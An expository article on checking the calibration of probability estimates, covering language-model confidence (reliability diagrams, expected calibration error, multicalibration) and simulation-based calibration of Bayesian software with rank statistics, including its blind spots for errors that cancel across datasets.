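# Prior-averaged and input-conditional calibration checks for the probability estimates of AI systems

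## What calibration means, and what it is averaged over

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions, gives each answer a 75% chance of being correct, and gets 75 right. By the usual test, which pools all the answers, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that 50 of the questions were about the capitals of US states and 50 asked for citations to academic papers, and that the model got all 50 capitals right but only 25 of the citations. Then 75% was too low for the capitals and much too high for the citations, so it was misleading to a user who asked for a citation. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two topics to make the point that a perfectly calibrated model can still be systematically overconfident on one subject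 and underconfident on another.

The 75% was right only for that mix of questions. If the next hundred contain 80 requests for citations and 20 for capitals, the same model, with the same accuracy on each type of question, gets 60 right.

### Confidence, true probability and the reliability diagram

Let x be an input and f(x) the confidence, which is the probability that the system reports for that input. The outcome Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The true conditional probability, η(x), is the probability that Y = 1 given x. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) calls the difference δ(x) = η(x) − f(x) the miscalibration field. It is negative where the system is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. In the example, δ averages +0.25 over the capitals and −0.25 over the citations, so it averages zero over the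 hundred questions.

η(x) is less innocent than it looks. If x includes both the question and the answer given, the answer is simply right or wrong, and Detommaso and colleagues point out that the "probability" may then be only 0 or 1. If x is the question alone and the model samples its answers at random, η(x) is the share of such samples that would be correct, which can lie anywhere in between. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, take a third line and define the true probability relative to all the information the algorithm has.

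The standard definition of calibration requires that P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value p. Among all inputs that receive confidence p, a fraction p of the answers should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hundred predictions at 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. The definition does not refer to η(x) at single inputs.

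A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration corresponds to the diagonal line. These diagrams come from weather forecasting, and *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) credits the first ones to Murphy and Winkler. Since few answers share the same confidence, analysts group them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot one point per bin.

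Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, accₘ is the share of correct answers in the bin and confₘ is the average confidence there. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) has an early version with ten bins. Three are enough to show the arithmetic, on 200 invented answers:

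| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (accuracy − confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0.30 | 16 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Middle | 60 | 0.60 | 33 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| High | 100 | 0.90 | 75 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.11. Taking absolute values stops the errors of different bins from cancelling, but errors within a bin can still cancel. This happens in the opening example, where all 100 answers are in one bin with accuracy 0.75 and confidence 0.75, so the ECE is zero despite these errors.

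A low ECE is also different from good discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Statisticians usually measure discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation of two heart-risk models on two million British patients. The AUCs were almost equal, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, the first model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second 206.

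### Four levels of conditioning

Each of these checks averages over a set of inputs, and the checks can be ordered by the size of that set.

| The check conditions on | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Average confidence equals the overall share correct |
| The confidence | Among inputs with confidence p, a share p is correct |
| The confidence and a group | The same, within each group of a chosen collection |
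| The input | f(x) = η(x) for every x |

The first two rows are marginal checks, the third is a group-conditional check and the last is an input-conditional check. Names vary across the literature. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, reserve "marginal calibration" for the first row and call the second "auto-calibration", while Detommaso and colleagues describe the second as a marginal guarantee. In medical statistics, the first, second and fourth rows are called "mean", "moderate" and "strong" calibration. Van Calster and colleagues add a "weak" level between mean and moderate, which requires that estimated risks be neither too high nor too low overall, and spread neither too widely nor too narrowly.

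Calibration at a finer level implies calibration at the coarser ones. Suppose f(x) = η(x) everywhere, and take any set of inputs that all received confidence p. The expected share of correct answers in that set is the average of η(x) over it, which equals the average of f(x), which is p. So the third and second rows hold, and averaging the second over all values of p gives the first. Going from groups to the whole population requires either that the groups divide up the inputs without overlap or that one of the groups is the set of all inputs. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives the medical version of this ordering, from strong to mean calibration. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) gives the corresponding order for forecasts of a number, from individual through group to average calibration.

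Passing one check does not imply passing the next, stricter one. If a model reports 0.9 on half its questions and 0.1 on the other half, and gets half of each set right, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.5. It passes the first check but fails the second badly. The model in the capitals and citations example passes the second but fails the third. It would pass the third for those two groups if it reported 100% for capitals and 50% for citations. But if its 25 correct citations were all to famous textbooks and its 25 wrong ones all to obscure articles, 50% would still be the wrong probability for every citation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the same defect in lending. A bank that assigns every member of a community the community's average chance of repayment is perfectly calibrated over that community, but it disadvantages the members who are good credit risks.

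That paper introduced multicalibration, which is the condition in the third row of the table applied to a large collection of groups that may overlap. It requires more than correct average confidence within each group. That weaker condition is called multi-accuracy, and it does not guarantee even the condition in the second row. For example, if the only group is the whole set of questions, the 0.9-and-0.1 model satisfies multi-accuracy but not the second row's condition.

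The checks also need different data. The first two need only pairs of confidence and outcome. Following a principle of the statistician Philip Dawid, Resin and colleagues limit their hierarchy to notions of this kind, of which auto-calibration is the strongest. Any stricter check also needs the inputs. The fourth level requires a correct probability for every combination of input features, a goal that Van Calster and colleagues call utopic. Even the second level takes a lot of data to check well. They cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

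The loss from stopping at the second level can be quantified. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a split of a model's expected squared error into three parts: a calibration part, irreducible chance, and "grouping loss", which is the variation of η(x) among inputs that share a confidence. In the opening example, the average of (f − Y)² is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875, and the calibration part is zero. Dividing the questions into capitals and citations shows that at least 0.0625 is grouping loss, because accuracy in each group differs from the shared confidence by 0.25, and 0.25² = 0.0625. The other 0.125 comes from the citations. It is all chance if each citation had a 50% chance of being right, and all grouping loss if some were certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong. A finer division might therefore reveal more grouping loss, so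 a figure obtained from known groups is a lower bound.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

So far we have treated f(x) as given. For a language model, we have to choose how to obtain it, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts the existing methods into three types.

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a probability estimate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the probability of the chosen letter. For free answers of several tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so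 that longer answers do not score lower just because of their length. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71. Commercial providers often withhold token probabilities.

Getting a stated percentage requires no such access, because the prompt asks for an answer together with the probability that it is correct. Some researchers instead use words such as "probably", but they then need a table or a model to convert the words into numbers. Terranova and colleagues found that speakers of different languages assign different probabilities to such words.

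The third source is agreement among sampled answers. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and if the most common answer appears six times, the confidence is 0.6, as in the worked example in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). The method requires ten runs and a rule for when two answers are the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard form before counting.

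These procedures can give quite different values of f(x) for the same model and question, and so can a single procedure when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang measured the token probabilities of fixed answers, changing only the text before them. The mean score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Saying that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little without specifying the procedure and the questions. For agents, which are models that act over many steps, the step should be specified too, because Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that pooling all steps can hide overconfidence in the late ones.

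### Prior, posterior and a second meaning of calibration

Bayesian statisticians often use "calibration" to mean something else. Their vocabulary can be introduced with a coin whose probability of landing heads, θ, is unknown. The prior is the probability distribution over θ before anyone tosses the coin. Here it is uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Ten tosses then give seven heads. The likelihood is the probability of that result for each possible θ, here 120 · θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data. Its mean is 8/12, about 0.67, and its central 80% runs from about 0.49 to 0.83.

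The prior and the rule for tossing together form a generative model, which can simulate both θ and the data. Suppose we draw a θ from the prior, toss a simulated coin with that θ ten times, and compute the exact posterior. If we repeat this many times, the 80% intervals will contain the θ used in the simulation 80% of the time. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the documentation of the statistical language Stan, states the general result that if the data come from the model, exact Bayesian inference under that model is calibrated by construction.

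In realistic problems nobody can write down the posterior exactly, so software approximates it, sometimes badly. A program that reported an interval of 0.60 to 0.74 for seven heads in ten would have computed the posterior incorrectly. Such errors can be exposed by simulating from the generative model and checking whether the intervals contain the true values as often as they should, or whether the ranks of the true values are distributed as they should be. This test doesn't depend on whether the model describes any actual coins.

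Whether the stated probabilities match the world is a separate question, and the answer depends on the prior. Suppose the program has no errors but every real coin is exactly fair. The 80% interval then contains 0.5 whenever ten tosses give three to seven heads, which happens 89% of the time. The posterior is correct under its model, but the interval's coverage for real coins is nine points too high. Coverage can also be right when the posterior is wrong, if a software error happens to offset an error in the prior.

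A test of the first kind checks whether a posterior was computed correctly under a model. The reliability diagram belongs to the second kind, as does nearly all work on language-model confidence, where the outcomes are graded answers and nobody has written down a prior or a rule that generates the questions. The word "input" means different things in the two settings. For a Bayesian computation, the input is a dataset, such as the record of ten tosses, and an input-conditional check tests whether the posterior is right for that dataset. For a language model, the input is a prompt, and the check tests whether the confidence is right for the answer to that prompt.

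## Simulation-based calibration with rank statistics

A test that statisticians routinely use on programs that compute posteriors can make a faulty program look better than a correct one. The tester picks a true value for the parameter, simulates data from it, runs the program on the data and checks whether the posterior covers the true value.

### Why recovering one true value proves nothing

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which checking whether a posterior interval contains the true value, using a single simulated measurement, fails a correct program and passes a faulty one. The unknown θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement y is drawn from N(θ, 1). The true value is 0, and the simulated measurement is 2.1, which is high but possible. The exact posterior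 has mean 1.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so its central 80% runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the true value. The faulty program uses a variance of 10 instead of 1 for both the prior and the measurement. Its posterior has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2.24, so its central 80% runs from −1.82 to 3.92 and includes the true value.

Simulating more datasets from the same true value doesn't solve the problem, because an exact 80% interval is guaranteed to have 80% coverage only on average over the prior, as with the fair coins in the previous section. Here the prior pulls every estimate towards 0, so the interval contains θ in 93% of simulations if θ is always 0, but in only 43% if θ is always 2.

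Simpson (2018) wrote in *better check yo self wreck yo self*, the blog post that announced the paper, that recovering parameters from simulated data "literally checks nothing". One reader objected that such runs catch a lot of bugs. Simpson's coauthor Andrew Gelman later conceded much of this objection in the post *Simulation-based calibration: Some challenges and directions for future research*, because modelling and computational problems are often so severe that one simulated dataset exposes them. Such a run can therefore provide good evidence of an error if the estimate is extremely far from the true value, but only very weak evidence that the program is correct if the estimate is close.

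### The procedure

Simulation-based calibration, or SBC, replaces the single true value with many values from the prior:

1. Draw a true value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset ỹ from the model, using that value.
3. Run the program on ỹ and collect L draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count the draws that are smaller than θ̃. This count is the rank statistic, a whole number from 0 to L.
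5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 N times, with a new true value and a new dataset each time.
6. Test whether the N ranks are spread evenly over the L + 1 possible values.

This is prior SBC, as opposed to the later posterior SBC, which takes its true values from the posterior for an observed dataset.

A model with several parameters yields one rank per parameter in each simulation. The tester can also rank any other single number that depends on the parameters (a test quantity). For a model of HIV in Kenya, Talts and colleagues ranked the average prevalence over a region, which the model computes from many parameters.

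One round can be worked by hand with the same normal model. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

exp(−θ²/2) · exp(−(y − θ)²/2) ∝ exp(−(θ − y/2)²),

which is the shape of a normal distribution with mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Suppose step 1 gives θ̃ = 0.60 and step 2 gives ỹ = 1.40. The exact posterior is then N(0.70, 1/2). Suppose that step 3, with L = 9, returns these draws, sorted here for convenience:

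−0.22, 0.17, 0.42, 0.56, 0.77, 1.02, 1.30, 1.48, 1.94

Four of them are below 0.60, so the rank is 4. In this simple model we can also calculate the posterior probability of a value below 0.60, which is 0.44. This is the probability integral transform (PIT) value, and the rank divided by L approaches it as the number of draws grows. We can't judge calibration from one rank, so we look at how the ranks from many rounds are distributed.

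### Why every rank is equally likely

The proof starts from two ways of writing the joint distribution of the parameter and the data:

p(θ) · p(y | θ) = p(y) · p(θ | y)

The left side describes the simulation, which drew the parameter first and then the data. The right side describes drawing the data first and then the parameter from the posterior given those data. Both orders give the same joint distribution, so given ỹ, the true value θ̃ is a draw from the exact posterior.

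If the program is correct, it adds L independent draws from that same posterior, so θ̃ and the new draws are L + 1 draws from one distribution. They are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them has the same probability. Barring ties, θ̃ therefore has probability 1/(L + 1) of taking each rank. In the worked round, the true value and the nine draws are ten numbers from N(0.70, 1/2), and the chance that the true value comes fifth is one in ten. Each rank is equally likely for every other simulated dataset too, and therefore also when the ranks of all N rounds are pooled.

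Talts and colleagues obtain the result with an integral. Let p be the PIT value of θ̃. Each posterior draw falls below θ̃ with probability p, so the rank has a binomial distribution, and p itself is uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging over p gives

∫₀¹ C(L, r) pʳ (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ʳ dp = 1/(L + 1)

for every rank r, where C(L, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the L draws.

The theorem holds for any L and any model, and nobody needs to know the exact posterior to use it. But the prior must be proper, meaning that its total probability is 1, because step 1 draws from it. If a parameter can only be 0 or 1, for example, many draws will tie with the true value, and counting only the smaller draws gives too many low ranks even for a correct program. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) place the true value at random among the draws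 that tie with it, and prove that this makes the ranks uniform again.

Modrák and colleagues also correct a common account of why SBC works. The ranks depend on the true value and the draws having the same distribution given each dataset. Talts and colleagues had motivated their theorem with a less specific fact, that the exact posteriors, averaged over simulated datasets, equal the prior. Modrák and colleagues construct wrong posteriors that meet this condition for a test quantity but fail SBC, and others that pass SBC but violate the condition.

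### From posterior quantiles to ranks

The idea comes from Samantha Cook's doctoral thesis and Cook, Gelman and Rubin's *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (2006). They divided the rank by L to get a quantile q between 0 and 1, and proved that for a correct program its distribution approaches the uniform as L goes to infinity. To test this, they converted each quantile to a standard normal value, Φ⁻¹(q), then squared these values and summed them over the N simulations. For a correct program, the sum should follow a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. Squaring matters because a faulty program can produce too many quantiles near both 0 and 1, which would cancel in a simple average.

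The method detected deliberately planted errors with only 20 simulations of 5,000 draws each. In one typical mistake, the code used a prior variance of 5 instead of the model's 5². Only the parameter with that prior and a ratio involving it had extreme results, so the output also indicated which lines of code were faulty.

The first of the method's two faults is that q is discrete. With L draws, it can take only L + 1 values, including 0 and 1, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite. At L = 5,000 this hardly matters in 20 simulations, but in 1,000 simulations of a correct program there is a 33% chance that at least one quantile is 0 or 1, which makes the sum unusable.

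The second fault is autocorrelation. Most Bayesian software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the parameter space in steps, so each draw tends to resemble the one before. Cook and colleagues explicitly allowed dependent draws, which are harmless when L is infinite but not when it is finite. If a chain gets stuck and returns 5,000 copies of one draw, the true value is above or below all of them, and every quantile is 0 or 1. Milder dependence also pushes the quantiles toward 0 and 1, but less strongly.

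Simpson recalls that the 2018 project began when the group wanted to use the 2006 procedure to compare models in two software packages, and kept getting bad results for models they knew worked. Their paper gives the example of a linear regression in Stan, where the histogram of quantiles was far from uniform even though Stan is very accurate for such models. Gelman published a correction to the 2006 article in 2017, and a year later Talts and colleagues replaced the quantile with the whole-number rank, whose distribution is exactly uniform at any L if the draws are independent.

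Because ranks are discrete, converting them back into coverage can still mislead people. *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog* (2026) uses L = 50 and counts how often the rank divided by 50 is between 0.05 and 0.95. Only 45 of the 51 possible ranks meet that condition, so perfect calibration gives 88% coverage, not 90%.

### Reading the histogram

Talts and colleagues plot the ranks as a histogram because its shape gives a clue to what is wrong. They learned how to interpret the shapes from the forecasting literature. In the normal model, we can see how the main shapes arise by calculating where the ranks fall when the program reports something other than N(y/2, 1/2). The figures below are for large L.

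| Posterior that the program reports | Ranks in the lowest tenth | In the middle fifth | In the highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Too narrow: standard deviation 0.5 | 18% | 14% | 18% | ∪ |
| Too wide: variance 5 | 0% | 58% | 0% | ∩ |
| Too high: mean raised by 0.3 | 20% | 18% | 4% | Falls from left to right |

The program in the second row uses the variance, 1/2, as the standard deviation. Its draws are too close together, so the true value too often lies outside most of them and the ranks pile up at both ends. The third row is the faulty program from the start of this section, which recovered θ = 0 well. Its draws spread so widely that the true value nearly always lies among the middle ones, and the ranks gather in the centre. In the last row the draws are too high, so too few of them fall below the true value and the ranks are too low. A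 bias in the posterior therefore shows up as a slope in the opposite direction.

The same shapes appear in real software. Talts and colleagues tested an automatic form of variational inference, which saves time by approximating the posterior with a simpler distribution. On the linear regression that Stan's usual sampler had handled well, this method badly underestimated the slope.

They also tested Stan's sampler on a model of the effect of coaching on test scores in eight schools. One of its parameters, τ, measures how much the effect differs between schools. When τ is close to 0, the school effects must be nearly equal, and the plausible region narrows to a funnel that the sampler cannot enter properly. The draws of τ were therefore too large and the ranks too low. Rewriting the model in a mathematically equivalent form without the funnel made the ranks uniform. One reason to rank several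 quantities is that the fault doesn't always appear in the same parameter. In a version of this test in Stan's documentation, with 200 simulations, τ looks well calibrated but the effect for the first school does not.

The shape of the histogram describes the error in the posterior but doesn't identify its cause. Talts and colleagues also got a ∪-shaped histogram from a program that computed accurately, because they simulated the true values from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted the model with a standard deviation of 1. Autocorrelated draws produce a similar shape, with spikes at one or both ends. SBC compares the code that simulates data with the code that fits the model, and Modrák and colleagues stress that a failure only shows that the simulator, the model code and the sampling algorithm do not all agree. Cook and colleagues trusted the simulator because it is easier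 to write. Errors that cancel across datasets can still leave the histogram flat.

### Choosing N, L and the bins

The number of simulations, N, determines how small an error the test can detect. A correct program puts 20% of its ranks in the two outer tenths. The program with the standard deviation of 0.5 puts 36% there, and 100 simulations are enough to detect the difference, because the expected count of 20 would vary by only about 4 by chance. If the standard deviation were only 5% too small, the share would be about 22.3%. In 1,000 simulations, the outer tenths would then hold about 23 more ranks than the expected 200. This excess is less than two standard errors, so detecting the error reliably would take several thousand simulations.

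SBC takes a lot of computation because each simulation requires a complete fit of the model, although the fits can run in parallel. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulations for three of their experiments and 1,000 for the Kenyan model, and none of these experiments took more than a few hours on computing clusters. SBC takes much less computation with amortised inference, which trains a neural network once on simulations to return a posterior for any new dataset, so step 3 needs no new fitting. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the rank test as the simplest check of their calibration.

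A larger L gives finer ranks. Talts and colleagues used 100 draws, but recommend 999 or 1,023 when combining neighbouring ranks, because the resulting 1,000 or 1,024 possible ranks divide evenly into bins. They suggest about 20 simulations per bin, so 1,000 simulations allow 50 bins. They draw a grey band around the expected count that should contain 99% of the chance variation in a bin, here from about 10 to 32. Since the band applies to each bin separately, roughly a third of correct programs would have at least one of the 50 bins outside it.

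Autocorrelated draws must first be thinned, which means keeping only every k-th draw. To choose k, the tester estimates the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry the same information:

N_eff = N_samp / (1 + 2 Σ ρₘ)

Here N_samp is the length of the chain, ρₘ is the correlation between draws m steps apart, and the sum runs over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the correlations are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, they sum to 9 and the denominator is 19. A chain of 3,000 draws is then equivalent to about 158 independent draws, and the tester keeps every 19th. Some correlation remains, but in the experience of Talts and colleagues it is too small to distort the histogram. They take spikes that persist after thinning as strong evidence that the chain is not exploring the posterior adequately.

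### A graphical test without bins

Whether a histogram check finds ranks uniform can depend on the choice of bins. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, plot the same sample of 250 values with 20 bins and with 50. Every bar stays within its 95% limits in the first plot, but some bars fall outside them in the second. Their alternative avoids bins by using F(z), the share of PIT values that are at most z, for each z between 0 and 1. Each PIT value is a rank divided by L. If the ranks are uniform, F(z) should be close to z, and the count N · F(z) has a binomial distribution, which gives limits for each point on the curve.

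A curve with many points is more likely to cross such limits somewhere, so the limits must be wider for a correct program's whole curve to stay inside them 95% of the time. To find this width, Säilynoja and colleagues simulate many uniform samples of size N and record the probability of the most extreme point on each sample's curve. The value that only 5% of samples fall below becomes the cutoff at every point. They also give a faster way to calculate the cutoff without simulation. In trials with samples of 100, the test detected several kinds of deviation about as well as specialised tests did, but it was somewhat weaker when the values cluster in the middle, as they do when posteriors are too wide.

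The usual plot shows F(z) − z, so perfect uniformity gives a flat line at zero. A given shape means something different here than in the histogram. For the program whose mean is 0.3 too high, the curve is at +0.10 at z = 0.1, +0.16 at z = 0.5 and +0.06 at z = 0.9. A simple bias therefore gives a ∩ if the draws are too high, or a ∪ if they are too low. For the program with the standard deviation of 0.5, the curve is at +0.08 at z = 0.1, zero in the middle and −0.08 at z = 0.9.

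This plot is now in regular use. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, used it with 999 simulations and found the ranks of its parameters α, β and δ consistent with uniformity. This tested the study's own statistical model of the choices and the software that fitted it, not any probability reported by a language model.

These plots can detect errors that hardly matter. Talts and colleagues used INLA, a fast approximate method, for the Kenyan HIV model. Every histogram bar stayed within the grey band, but the cumulative curve showed slightly too many low ranks. They still considered INLA a good approximation for Kenya, where about 5.4% of people had HIV, but not for a country such as Australia, where the rate was 0.1% and nearly all the counts would be zero.

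Gelman's later post points out that SBC tests whether the computation is exactly right, but most Bayesian software is only approximate, so it should fail the test given enough simulations. He would prefer a measure of how far the posterior is off. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the simulations to adjust the posterior intervals so that their coverage is roughly right.

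## What the prior-averaged guarantee leaves out

Uniform ranks show that the posterior for one test quantity is calibrated on average over datasets simulated from the prior. To put this exactly, let q(x | y) be the probability that the PIT value is at most x when the simulated dataset is y. A correct program has q(x | y) = x for every dataset, but the pooled ranks only test whether

∫ q(x | y) p(y) dy = x for every x between 0 and 1,

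where p(y) is the probability of simulating y. Modrák and colleagues prove that the reported posterior of the test quantity is exactly right for a given dataset if and only if q(x | y) = x for that dataset. So if a program has a wrong posterior and still meets the averaged condition, the ranks must be non-uniform for some datasets, and these deviations must cancel. With a limited number of simulations, a program can also pass without meeting the condition, because the deviation is too small to see. Talts and colleagues warned from the start that their test does not guarantee that the posterior will cover the true value for any single observation.

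### Faults in a small share of datasets

Suppose a program is correct for 98% of simulated datasets, but for the other 2% its posterior is so low that the true value always ranks in the top tenth. In 500 simulations, we expect 49 such ranks from the first group and 10 from the second, for a total of 59. A correct program would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.7, so the expected excess is only 1.3 standard deviations. Raising it to three would take 2,500 simulations. The program's central 80% intervals contain the true value in 78.4% of all simulations, which is close to the nominal 80%, but they never contain it for the faulty 2%.

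The fault would be obvious to a tester who knew where to look, because all ten ranks would fall in the top tenth by chance only once in ten billion times.

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example using a model of 50 groups with five observations each. Like the eight-schools model, it can be written in two mathematically equivalent forms. The sampler faces a funnel in the first form when the groups hardly differ and the observations are noisy, and in the second when the groups differ a lot and the noise is small. In 500 simulations from the prior, the ranks looked uniform for both forms, but 12% of the fits of the first form produced sampler warnings of possible bias.

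### Errors that cancel

More simulations will eventually reveal a diluted fault, but they don't help if errors cancel exactly. In the normal model used earlier, θ is drawn from N(0, 1) and y from N(θ, 1). F is the exact posterior distribution function, so F(θ) is the posterior probability of a value below θ. A faulty program whose errors cancel this way reports √F when y is positive and 1 − √(1 − F) when y is negative. At y = 1.40, the exact median is 0.70 and the reported median is 0.22. At y = −1.40, they are −0.70 and −0.22.

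For any dataset, u = F(θ̃) is uniform, because the true value θ̃ is a draw from the exact posterior. When y is positive, the reported PIT value is √u. This is at most x when u is at most x², which has probability x², so the PIT values have density 2x. When y is negative, the same argument gives 2(1 − x). Half of the simulated measurements are positive, so the density over all simulations is

½ · 2x + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1.

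The histogram is therefore exactly flat, however many simulations the tester runs.

| Simulations | True value in the lowest tenth of the reported posterior | Above its median | In its highest tenth | Inside its central 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y positive | 1% | 75% | 19% | 80% |
| y negative | 19% | 25% | 1% | 80% |
| All | 10% | 50% | 10% | 80% |

The last column shows that the central intervals have the right coverage even within each half, so a tester who split the simulations by the sign of y but checked only coverage would not detect the fault. Nearly all the true values that fall outside the interval are above it when y is positive and below it when y is negative. The errors for capitals and citations in the opening example cancel in the same way.

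Weather forecasters knew about this problem before SBC existed. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 forecasts by a "master forecaster" who assigns each one to a randomly chosen student. One student's mean is half a unit too high, another's is half a unit too low, and the third's variance is 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, but the cumulative distribution of the PIT values is never more than 0.0032 from uniform. Detecting such a small deviation would take on the order of 100,000 forecasts. They took the example from *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), in which Hamill warned that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat rank histogram.

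### A program that ignores the data

The square-root program is contrived, but a simple coding error can have a similar effect. Suppose a program leaves out the likelihood and so returns the prior for every dataset. Then the true value and the L draws are all independent draws from the prior, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank. This holds for any test quantity that depends only on the parameters, and for any number of simulations.

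In the normal model, such a program reports an 80% interval of −1.28 to 1.28 whatever the measurement, while the exact interval at y = 2.1 is 0.14 to 1.96. The true value is above the reported median of 0 in 75% of the simulations with positive y and in 25% of those with negative y, as in the table. For a coin with a uniform prior and a single toss, the two faulty programs are identical. F(θ) is θ² after heads and 1 − (1 − θ)² after tails. Taking √F after heads and 1 − √(1 − F) after tails gives θ both times, which is the distribution function of the uniform prior.

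A program that ignores only some of the data can also pass, because it reports the correct posterior for a smaller dataset. Martin Modrák described a case of this on the Stan users' forum, in the thread *SBC doesn't guard against ignoring (some) data/parameters*. An indexing error had made his model skip the last data point in each group, and the model still passed SBC "with flying colors".

A program that ignores its data and returns the prior is like a forecaster who issues the long-run climate as the forecast every day. To rule out such forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, among those that are calibrated. The analogous check on a Bayesian program compares the spread of the posterior with that of the prior. It catches a program that ignores all the data, but not necessarily one that ignores half. *Limits of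 SBC*, a guide to the SBC package for R, gives an example with ten data points per simulation. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30, and the posterior from only five of the points has 0.41. Both are far below the prior's 1, so the comparison does not reveal that the second posterior ignores half the data.

### Test quantities that use the data

SBC with the usual test quantities cannot detect a program that returns the prior, but Modrák and colleagues argue that this is a limit of those quantities, not of SBC. The ranks of a correct program are uniform for each dataset separately, so the tester may rank any function of the parameters and the data. Many statisticians had concluded that SBC could never detect such a program. Dax, Heimel and Louppe still warn in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) that calibration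 tests average over observations, so biases can cancel and a model returning the prior passes.

In the cancellation example, we can rank sign(y) · θ, which is θ when y is positive and −θ when it is negative. Reversing the sign reverses the ranks, so the density for negative y changes from 2(1 − x) to 2x, matching the density for positive y. The PIT values then have density 2x overall. In 100 simulations, about 75 are above one half, compared with about 50 for a correct program, a difference of five standard deviations. This method also keeps all the simulations in one test, unlike splitting them by the sign of y.

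Modrák and colleagues prove that for every wrong posterior, some quantity of this kind fails the check. The exact posterior density divided by the reported density is one that always does. Where the reported density is too high, this ratio is low and the program draws values too often. Where the ratio is high, true values are more common than the program's draws. The true value therefore tends to rank too high for every dataset with a wrong posterior, so errors on different datasets cannot cancel in the average.

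Computing this ratio requires the exact posterior, but the ratio explains why some simpler quantities work. A rank depends only on the order of the values, so two quantities that order the parameter values the same way for each dataset give the same test. For the square-root program, the ratio is 2√F when y is positive, which rises with θ, and 2√(1 − F) when y is negative, which falls with θ. Ranking sign(y) · θ is therefore the same as ranking the ratio. For a program that returns the prior, the ratio is the posterior divided by the prior. This is proportional to the likelihood p(y | θ), so it gives the same ranks.

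Modrák and colleagues recommend checking the likelihood, or its logarithm, by default alongside the individual parameters. The true value produced the data, so it usually fits them better than a draw from the prior does. In the normal model, it fits better than a prior draw about 70% of the time, but better than a draw from the exact posterior only 50% of the time. The square-root program also fails the log-likelihood check, because on average the true value fits the data better than more than 60% of the program's draws.

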